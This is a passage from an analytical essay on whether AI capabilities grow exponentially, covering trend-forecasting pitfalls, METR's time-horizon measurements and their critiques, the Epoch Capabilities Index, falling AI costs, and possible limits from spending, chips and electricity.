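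Kurzweil's predictions for specific years test a longer chain of reasoning, from trends in computing to products and habits. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, recruited volunteers to grade 172 predictions for 2009 from a 1999 book by Kurzweil. Of their grades, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions correct in one tally and 127 of 147 in another. The often repeated accuracy rate of 86% comes from the 127 of 147, and Luu disputes it in *Futurist predictions*.

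His predictions for 2019, from the same book, did worse. When 34 volunteers graded 105 of them, about a quarter of the grades were "true" or "weakly true", and half were "false". The volunteers unanimously rejected several predictions about virtual reality, such as that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye. Other predictions failed because people didn't want what the technology allowed. Most meetings and teaching could have been remote in 2019, but that happened only in 2020, because of the pandemic.

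These grades are rough because many predictions were vague or overlapped, and nobody knows what another well-informed person would have scored in 1999. Still, the record suggests that a forecaster can be broadly right about computing power and wrong about what people will do with it.

### Why early data don't reveal a ceiling

If a trend is really the lower part of a logistic curve, it would help to know the ceiling in advance. The difficulty is visible in the formula. Well before the inflection point, the logistic curve is approximately

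$$x(t) \approx K e^{r(t-t_m)} = \left(K e^{-r t_m}\right)e^{rt}$$

where $K$ is now the ceiling and $t_m$ the date of the inflection point. The two appear only as the product in brackets. If we double the ceiling and move the inflection point one doubling time later, the early curve stays the same. Early data can therefore determine the growth rate $r$ quite well while leaving the ceiling almost completely open.

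Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, gives a numerical illustration. He generated points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at time 0, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and asked standard software to recover the ceiling:

| Data end at time | Share of ceiling reached | Estimated ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 12% | no solution found |
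| 0 | 50% | no solution found |
| 2 | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Even when growth was nearly over, some estimates of the ceiling were 70% too high. More early data would not have fixed this. One of Cook's readers fitted 10,000 simulated points from the first stretch and recovered the growth rate to within about 10%, but the ceiling remained poorly determined.

Cook's noise is large compared with the earliest values, which makes the task harder than necessary, but even small errors can hide a ceiling. Over the five doublings that bring a logistic curve to a fifth of its ceiling, an exponential with a doubling time about 6% longer than the original stays within 5% of the curve. Yearly shocks to the cost of a technology are often larger than 5%. When the curve reaches a fifth of its ceiling, its inflection point is only two of the original doubling times away. *Why sigmoids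 are so hard to predict* plots an exponential that stays within 0.02, in absolute terms, of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 until the curve's midpoint.

Forecasters disagree about how early they can usefully estimate the ceiling of a logistic curve. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, reports the view that no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy before the midpoint. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) does get an estimate from early and middle data, but with an extremely wide margin of error. *Forecasting* also warns that fitting programs tend to make the curve level off as early and as low as possible, and it advises forecasters to prefer the fit with the highest ceiling. This bias may help explain why logistic forecasts so often turn out too low, such as the one that had internet use levelling off at 72% of the population.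 Logistic fits to AI data have the same problem.

An exponential forecast doesn't include a level at which growth stops, and in a logistic forecast made early, that level is mostly a guess. Someone who expects a slowdown therefore needs evidence beyond the growth curve itself, such as a physical limit, a shortage of some input or a known number of potential customers.

### When users run out

The number of potential customers limits how many people adopt a product, but not how good it becomes. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, studied 18 products in the United States, from the car to medical scanners. Adoption followed the usual S-curve. Cars took about 17 years to reach 10% of households, at 0.6 percentage points a year, and then gained more than 3 points a year. Products based on faster-improving technologies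 generally spread faster.

Performance kept improving at the same pace even as the market filled up and adoption slowed. This is some evidence against a strict reading of Wright's law, under which improvement should slow when production grows more slowly. But replacement sales can keep production growing after nearly every household owns the product. All 18 products eventually reached more than half of their market, so the study doesn't cover technologies that failed.

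Steady improvement can also produce a sudden change in use. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, propose that adoption takes off when a new technology becomes about as good as the one it replaces. They compared sending music and video over the internet with sending discs by post, measured by the amount of media delivered per dollar, and the results broadly supported the idea. These are only two cases, both from the same technology. But growth in users can clearly speed up or slow down sharply while the technology improves at a constant rate. Slower growth in the number of people using AI would therefore be poor evidence that AI had stopped improving.

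### One long curve from many short ones

Performance can also level off, and a broader trend can survive if a new technology takes over. Suppose that technologies arrive every $T$ years and that each has a ceiling $c$ times as high as the one before. If each follows a logistic curve, their total is

$$x(t) = \sum_i \frac{K_0\,c^{\,i}}{1+e^{-r(t-iT)}}$$

Moving $T$ years ahead shifts every technology along by one place and multiplies the sum by $c$, so the long-run growth rate is $\ln c / T$. For example, if each technology has a ceiling 1,000 times as high as the previous one's and arrives 20 years later, the total doubles every two years. The growth rate of the individual technologies, $r$, doesn't affect this result, as long as each one initially grows faster than the chain as a whole.

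Long exponential growth depends entirely on how often successor technologies arrive and how much better they are. If the next one doesn't arrive, growth stops near the limit of the last technology. This is hard to predict from a chart of the total, because a successor contributes almost nothing to the total until it is about to take over.

The standard example is computing since 1900, where another method was available whenever one of the first four in Kurzweil's chain approached its limits. The joined curve rises faster than a single exponential, because in Kurzweil's own data the doubling time shrinks. Farmer and Lafond note that other long-run studies also find faster than exponential improvement, so Moore's law may be a good approximation only over 50 years or less. Nordhaus (2007), one of the studies they cite, finds a major break in the trend around the Second World War.

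The same thing happened on a smaller scale within integrated circuits. The clock speed of ordinary processors, the number of steps they take per second, rose from about 5 million in the late 1970s to nearly 4 billion around 2005. It has since reached only about 6 billion, because faster chips ran too hot. Chip makers instead put several processors on each chip, and later sold graphics chips with thousands of small ones, so calculations per dollar kept growing exponentially after clock speed stopped. An exponential trend in a broad measure can last longer because more inventions can keep it going.

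The four successful handovers in Kurzweil's chain are less reassuring than they sound, because people draw these charts for functions that did find successors. Aircraft speed is a counterexample. The official speed record rose from about 204 km/h in 1913 to about 3,330 km/h in 1965, doubling roughly every 13 years. Jet engines took over as propellers approached their limits, as the theory of successive technologies would suggest. If the trend had continued, the record would now be around 88,000 km/h, more than twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. The actual record for a jet aircraft with a crew is about 3,530 km/h, set in 1976. The trend ended even though it had lasted 52 years by 1965.

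Airliners stopped getting faster even earlier, although a supersonic successor existed. Concorde used several times as much fuel per passenger, and many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Buyers preferred cheaper tickets. A trend can thus end because the next step isn't worth the money, even when engineers know how to take it. The same might happen to AI if each further improvement cost more than customers or investors would pay.

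Trends can also speed up. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that around 2010 the cost of reaching orbit began to fall faster with each doubling of the total payload launched. Its central forecast is that the cost will fall from roughly $3,800 per kilogram to $300 by 2040. A forecaster using only the data up to 2010 would have expected much slower progress.

### From other technologies to AI

Other technologies give us a rough base rate for how long a trend lasts. In the long series that AI Impacts collected, periods of progress lasted 20 years on average. If we assume that a period is equally likely to end in any year, it has about a 78% chance of lasting another five years and a 61% chance of lasting another ten. These numbers are crude because of how AI Impacts chose its series and identified the plateaus. But both they and the backtests suggest that a trend that has lasted some years is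 more likely than not to last a few more.

This is a reasonable starting point for AI, and it puts some burden of proof on anyone who expects progress to stop next year. Specific evidence should override it, such as evidence about how long companies can keep increasing their spending on computing power. The backtests concern cost, so they apply most directly to the falling price of a fixed AI ability. They are a weaker guide to benchmark scores or task lengths, which have a different kind of noise. Many benchmarks also have a maximum score.

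AI's doubling time has to come from measurements of AI rather than from the base rate, because technologies improve at such different speeds that an average across them would be meaningless for AI.

Other technologies can't supply a threshold for advanced AI either. A threshold for solar power is easy to define because solar modules compete with other sources of electricity on price. Farmer and Lafond consider a rival that costs a third as much as solar modules did in 2013 and gets no cheaper. If solar costs fall by about 10% a year, solar is expected to match the rival's price after 11 years. The calculation is simple because the rival has a price, and advanced AI has no equivalent number.

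## The measured growth of AI capabilities

AI has no natural unit of output like transistors per chip or watts per dollar. Most tests are scored by the percentage of questions a model gets right, which can't grow exponentially for long because it can't exceed 100. Researchers avoid this limit by measuring the length of task a model can finish, combining many tests on a scale with no maximum, or tracking the cost of reaching a fixed score. Each approach shows fast progress, though not always in a unit that means much outside the tests.

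### Measuring a time horizon

The best-known measure of AI capabilities comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time that people with the right expertise typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time the model takes doesn't count. METR uses task length because AI agents, models that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves, seem to fail less from lack of knowledge than from trouble stringing steps together, according to its 2025 summary of the same title.

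Each task consists of written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays software engineers to attempt the tasks and times them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the usual number of attempts as about four per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Models then get the same instructions and attempt each task several times on their own.

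For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability, and $\beta$ is the amount by which the log odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the horizon is

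$$h_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.6 and the horizon is one hour, the curve predicts 77% success on 15-minute tasks, 23% on four-hour tasks and 8% on 16-hour tasks. METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale. METR fits the curves without using release dates, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth.

The 50% success rate that defines a one-hour horizon largely describes the share of hour-long tasks a model can do, rather than its chance of success on each one. When Nguyen and Fithian grouped repeated runs of the same model on the same task, 83% of the groups were all successes or all failures. If the runs were independent, METR's type of curve would predict about 60%.

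### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 took people less than about half a minute, 97 took between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were AI research problems that took at least eight hours.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new tasks changed the trend:

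| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the earliest models, so the top right figure combines old and new estimates. A doubling every 196 days is 3.6-fold growth a year, and a doubling every 89 days is 17-fold. Over three years the two rates differ by a factor of about 100, so a forecast depends heavily on the starting year. It also depends on the tasks. METR's estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which METR thinks happened because the added tasks had a slightly different spread of difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two suites share 155 tasks, so they do not confirm each other as separate experiments would.

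By early 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what the suite could measure. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the leading model at the end of 2026. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, but that she shouldn't take the 12 hours literally. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In May, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, the last model in this series, at 16 hours or more. The interval was again wide, because so few of the tasks were hard enough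 to show the limit of the model's ability.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). This doubling time means tenfold growth a year, faster than for any of the 30 technologies that Triulzi and Magee measured. It isn't clear evidence of a further acceleration, though, because at about 110 days it falls between the January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024.

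### Tasks that need judgement

The same update included tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

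A likely reason is the way companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a computer can check success cheaply, as in programming and mathematics. Whether a model has chosen a promising research direction takes longer to judge, and the result is less clear. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, where models worked without external tools, although there were too few early results to rule out an acceleration. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to check.

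METR's judgement tasks don't show how fast models are improving at them, because the models scored zero and a doubling time can't be calculated from zero. The language models of 2019 would also have scored zero on programming tasks that take a person an hour, and a few years later models could do many of them. The result does show that models with a work-week horizon in programming can still fail to design a useful experiment, but not how long that will last.

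### What the reanalyses change

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line with a flexible rising curve $f$:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

All 26 models in their data share the same $f$, but each model $j$ has its own ability $\alpha_j$. They repeatedly fitted the formula to four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. The formula did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, and so did a more elaborate version that estimates a difficulty for each task.

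The fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is only slightly harder for a model than one that takes five. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models and differ most for models of the GPT-4 era, where some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

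By METR's revised estimates, the horizon doubled about six and a half times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Roughly three of those doublings, from 3.5 minutes to half an hour, fell in the flat stretch, so nearly half of the apparent growth since 2023 took relatively little improvement in ability. But the rise from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to a work week lies wholly outside that stretch, and it still amounts to three doublings in at most a year. This suggests that the fast trend isn't an artefact of the flat stretch, though the check is rough because the task suite changed in between. Nguyen and Fithian also caution that difficulty might rise faster or slower for tasks longer than 30 hours, the most their data cover, and the latest horizons are already beyond that point.

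*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human completion times used to calculate the horizons. METR treats these times as exact, even when they come from a few attempts or a guess, and ignores failed attempts. Allowing for the uncertainty in the times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, since people who fail would presumably have needed longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

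It makes sense that the doubling time is much steadier than the level. If every human time is too long by the same factor, correcting the error moves the whole line on the logarithmic chart down without changing its slope. At one doubling every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date when a model reaches a given length by a little over four months either way, and even a tenfold error shifts it by only a year.

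A stable doubling time in the past doesn't determine the future shape of the curve. Jonas Moss fitted four statistical models to METR's data in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026). All four fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Objections to the tasks and timings

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart is beyond repair. His most serious complaint is about the people METR timed. METR recruited them mostly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being fastest. They knew little about the code they had to work on. When METR tried some real problems from its own software, the engineers who maintained that software were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired. Witkin infers that a five-hour horizon might correspond to an hour of work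 by a suitable expert.

METR replies that the trend would matter even if the levels were off by a factor of ten. That is right if the error is the same for short and long tasks, but Witkin argues that it may not be. Specialists might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose METR's time estimates are accurate for one-minute tasks but five times the true length for 16-hour tasks, with the error growing smoothly in between. The true horizon would then double about every 4.7 months, compared with a measured 3.6.

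Other errors would make measured growth too slow. METR found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That overhead inflates the times for short tasks more than for long ones. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data, the long tasks would take an ordinary engineer even longer than METR recorded. Errors in the two directions could partly cancel, and none of them seems large enough to turn a doubling time of months into one of years. Witkin also points out that METR never calculated intervals for the human times, and he is confident they would be enormous. They may be, but when ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in those times, the intervals around the models' horizons widened only modestly.

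About a third of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of METR's original suite have solutions online, so models may have been trained on them. This could inflate measured capabilities, and it could also inflate their growth rate if newer models have memorized more of the solutions.

Critics also say that the tasks are too tidy, and Kwa and colleagues made much the same point. A program can score every task, the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it, no other agents are involved, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", and no model of the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin would have made that the headline result. Kwa and colleagues replied that performance had improved at a similar rate on both halves, which again suggests that progress on messier tasks comes later but follows the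 same trend. However, even the messiest of these tasks had an automatic score, so the comparison is weak evidence about work without one. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the benchmark figures.

Most of the tasks involve software, so in 2025 METR calculated horizons in other fields and found rapid growth in several of them. But for video understanding, the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of a model's success. Nguyen and Fithian note that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A horizon is close to meaningless in such fields, because a small $\beta$ makes $h_{50}=2^{\alpha/\beta}$ extremely sensitive to small changes in success rate. With $\beta$ at 0.1, raising a model's success rate from 50% to 52.5% would double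 its horizon, whereas with $\beta$ at 0.6 the rate would have to reach 65%.

The method works better for mathematics. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies it to a public collection of mathematical programming problems and obtains usable horizons. But the paper treats these horizons as specific to that benchmark, because they depend on the people chosen for comparison and on the mix of problems.

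The last common objection is that nobody would employ a worker who fails half the time. METR therefore also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter but has grown at a similar rate. In the logistic model it is

$$h_{80} = h_{50}\times 2^{-1.39/\beta}$$

or about a fifth of the 50% horizon when $\beta$ is 0.6. If $\beta$ stays the same from model to model, the two horizons must double at the same speed, and a model reaches any given length at 80% success about eight months after another reached it at 50%. By the same formula, 99% success would take about 28 months.

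Those delays are only illustrative, particularly the longer one. METR's curve has two parameters and can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately, so better results on very hard tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon, as METR's January 2026 note on the metric's limits explains. Moss puts the error in the 80% horizons at an order of magnitude. The repeated runs suggest that failures may be less of a problem in practice than the 50% figure implies. If a model usually succeeds or usually fails at a given task, an employer who learns which tasks it can do will see far fewer failures.

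METR has always acknowledged that it has too few long tasks. In January it called its intervals "still very wide", and in a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions it reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Its main response to the shortage has been to add longer tasks in the November update.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

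Any single set of tasks eventually becomes too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built by Epoch AI, deals with this by combining many benchmarks. Anson Ho and colleagues set out the method in 2025. It assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer estimates all these numbers together. Two models that never took the same test can still go on one scale, provided that other models connect them. As easy benchmarks fill up, harder ones take over, so the index has no maximum.

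A rising line on the index shows that newer models do better across many tests. A straight one doesn't show that anything physical is growing exponentially, or even linearly, because the scale is partly a matter of convention. To see this, define a new capability $c = e^{C}$ and a new difficulty $d = e^{D}$. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are then

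$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \left(\frac{c}{d}\right)^{a}$$

This is the same model with the same predictions. If $C$ rises by a constant amount each year, $c$ grows exponentially, and we could not determine from any benchmark result which of the two is the "real" capability. This ambiguity doesn't arise for transistors, because we can count them.

A straight line on the index implies that the odds of success on a fixed benchmark grow exponentially. If the odds double every six months, a series of models that starts at 1% reaches 56% after three and a half years and over 99% after seven. The index would rise by equal steps throughout, but someone looking only at the score would see slow progress, then a rapid rise, then a plateau.

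METR's time horizon is close to being an ability index like this one, labeled in human times. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability $\alpha$ from METR's data, without converting it to human time, and rescaled the estimates to match METR's chart. The rescaled estimates were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons, with an $R^2$ of 0.996.

Those human times are still useful because researchers can check whether they predict difficulty. Sometimes they don't, as with tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. The Epoch index doesn't use human times, but it covers a much wider range of tests. It also doesn't show what score a model would need to do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither of the two models at the top of the index met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

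### The falling cost of a given score

Cost is easier to interpret because it is measured in dollars. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving every 3.2 months. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents to 0.04 cents a question. That 750-fold fall is equivalent to more than 80-fold a year, which is faster than the average.

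The comparison in Epoch AI's title agrees with the engineering data. On the continuous scale that Triulzi and Magee use, a 13-fold yearly fall is a slope of 2.56, about four times that of optical fibre, the fastest of their 30 technologies. Genome sequencing became about 2.8 times cheaper each year between 2007 and 2015, its fastest period. But sequencing kept up that pace for eight years and the optical fibre data cover 14, while language models have been on sale for only a few. A fair comparison would use the first years of each technology, but for many of the others nobody kept good records of those years.

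The falling price of a given benchmark score may also overstate how fast useful work is getting cheaper. Developers know the popular benchmarks and can train a small model to do well on them, so it might match an older, larger model on the test but do worse elsewhere. It is unclear how much of the 13-fold figure this explains. It would have to explain a great deal for AI costs to be falling only as fast as those of other technologies, since even a fourfold yearly fall would be faster than that of DNA sequencing in its best years.

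The cost trend applies only to abilities that some model already has, so it can't be used to predict when a new ability will appear, but it does affect how quickly the ability spreads afterwards. At this rate, a task that costs $1,000 when a model can first do it would cost about $77 a year later, $6 after two years and less than 50 cents after three. A dangerous capability that only a well-funded group can afford at first could soon be available to almost anyone, unless developers restrict access.

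### Which measures are exponential

The evidence for exponential change is strongest for cost, because its unit doesn't depend on a statistical model, but this evidence covers only benchmark scores that AI has already reached. On software and related technical tasks that a program can score, the time horizon has grown roughly exponentially from seconds to about a work week, and its doubling time has shortened from about seven months to about four. The growth from 2 to 30 minutes is weaker evidence than it appears, and nobody yet knows whether tasks that take people months are proportionally harder for models. Whether growth on the Epoch index is exponential depends on how one chooses to label the axis.

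Premise 4, that AI is an exponential field with a short doubling time, is therefore well supported for checkable technical work and unproven for work that depends on judgement. Some dangers depend mostly on checkable work. A program can verify whether an attack on a computer system works, so finding security flaws is the type of task at which these trends are fastest. Replacing a research team also requires deciding which experiments are worth running, and the only evidence on that ability is a score of zero from November 2026, so there is no trend to extend.

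## Whether AI progress will slow, hold its rate or accelerate

The argument for short deadlines depends on AI continuing to improve quickly at checkable work for a few more years. In 2026, researchers made serious cases for a slowdown, for steady growth and for acceleration. Several of their forecasts can now be checked against newer models, and most of those were too low.

### An S-curve that levels off within hours

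*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that had successively led METR's chart, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. METR had also tried a logistic curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

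The choice of error measure probably explains much of the difference. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for a two-second horizon and a two-hour one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. If their curve put GPT-2's horizon at two minutes, when METR's figure is about two seconds, it would be wrong by a factor of 60 but add only about 4 to the squared error in minutes. If it put GPT-5.1 Codex Max at 130 minutes, when METR measured 162, it would be wrong by only 20% but add about 1,000. The newest few models therefore determine almost all of Ge and colleagues' fit.

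On this measure the logistic curve fits much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because METR fitted its line on the other scale. A rough refit of the logistic curve to METR's published horizons gives a ceiling of about three and a half hours. Extended backwards, the refitted curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, whereas METR measured several minutes.

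Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month, exceeded the paper's ceiling of three and a half hours. Even the bottom of METR's 95% interval for the model is 5.3 hours. By November the leading models had horizons of about a work week, more than ten times the ceiling. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but the January change raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55%, so new tasks are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

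### Progress as a product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues also have a more interesting model, which gives a reason for a slowdown. Language models improved at first because companies made them larger and trained them on more data. From September 2024, companies also trained them to reason step by step before answering. The model treats base ability $b$ and reasoning ability $r$ as separate logistic curves and multiplies them:

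$$h(t) = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\bigl(1+\gamma_2\, r(t)\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is the horizon, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants, and $r$ is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

A theorem in the paper describes what happens when $k$ such curves, with inflection points a distance $\alpha \geq 2$ apart, multiply together:

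$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-i\alpha)}}$$

Before the first inflection point, each of the $k$ S-curves grows roughly like $e^x$, so their product grows like $e^{kx}$. Each time a curve levels off, the product's growth rate drops by about one. With three curves, the rate goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, and after the last inflection point the product stays between a quarter and 1. Overlapping S-curves can therefore look like one long exponential for a while, especially when the data are noisy.

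The plateau follows from the assumption that the number of factors is fixed. If new factors arrive often enough, growth can continue, as it did in computing when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Ge and colleagues say that exponential growth will end without breakthroughs, but they leave others to judge how likely those are. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI companies will find something else as productive as reasoning training, which can't be determined from the theorem.

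The product model's projection stays close to METR's original seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 162 minutes gives a little under six hours by that date. Reasoning is then only just past its inflection point, where a logistic curve is at half its ceiling, so it can add at most about one more doubling. The plateau is therefore not far above 12 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May was already at least 16 hours, so progress was faster than both the S-curve and the seven-month exponential that the paper was criticising.

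This doesn't undermine the paper's stated aim of showing how fragile exponential forecasts are. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they are not offering a rigorous forecast. A logistic curve with a ceiling of several years of human work would fit everything measured up to November 2026. At the recent pace, raising the ceiling tenfold delays the inflection point by only about a year.

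Tests of other curves don't rule out a slowdown either. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to early data and compared how well they predicted later results, but all eight were straight or bent upwards on its scales, so none represented a slowdown. The three measures that had sped up were best described by two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. That looks more like a single change of speed than continuous acceleration.

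### Limits on money, chips and electricity

A better reason to expect a slowdown is that AI companies can't keep increasing their inputs at the current rate. In February 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year on data centres and other long-lived assets, about 60% more than in 2025. At that growth rate, they would spend about $4.3 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of American output. Spending could keep growing that fast for a few years, but probably not for ten unless AI itself makes the economy much larger.

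Computing power has grown faster than spending. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year. Data centres' electricity use is growing far more slowly. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) put it at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and projected about 945 in 2030, which is growth of 15% a year and would mean roughly 550 in 2026. Computing can grow faster than electricity use for a while because newer chips do more work per unit of energy and AI is taking up a larger share of data centres. But power stations and grid connections take years to build, so electricity could well limit growth before money does.

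Companies need revenue to pay for all this. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd attributes this apparent acceleration to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

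Combined revenue growth can speed up considerably even when each company grows at a constant rate. Suppose one company has 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Once the faster-growing company has nearly all the revenue, combined growth can speed up further only if that company's growth does.

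Companies could at first expand the computing power they used for reinforcement learning much faster than their total, because it was a small share of the total. If reinforcement learning starts at 10% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, it takes up the whole budget after two and a half years and can then grow only as fast as the total. Some forecasters expected this kind of slowdown to begin in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figures don't show one yet.

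Slower hardware growth would slow some parts of AI progress more than others. In older figures from *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, the hardware for running models grows 2.5-fold a year and the computing power needed to run a model of given ability falls tenfold, so the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year. Even with no new hardware, it could grow tenfold a year for as long as the efficiency gains lasted, though researchers need computing power to find those gains.

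### A forecast that held the rate steady

Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 is a useful test of simple extrapolation, because she published her reasoning and revised it within two months. She calculated that the long-run trend, a little less than two doublings a year, would give somewhat under 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

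In February, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, but only four reliably. By March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was that tasks would have to be over 100 hours long before agents failed half of them.

The size of the miss depends on which doubling time one extends. These projections start from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in late November 2025 and use the doubling times that METR published later in January:

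| Trend extended | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| models since 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours |
| models since 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours |
| models since 2024 | 89 days | 122 hours |

Faisal reports a work week, or about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra. That is close to the middle row, so assuming steady growth at the rate since 2023 would have given a good forecast. Cotra's January median was too low mainly because she gave most weight to the slow early years. Her error is therefore only weak evidence that progress accelerated during 2026.

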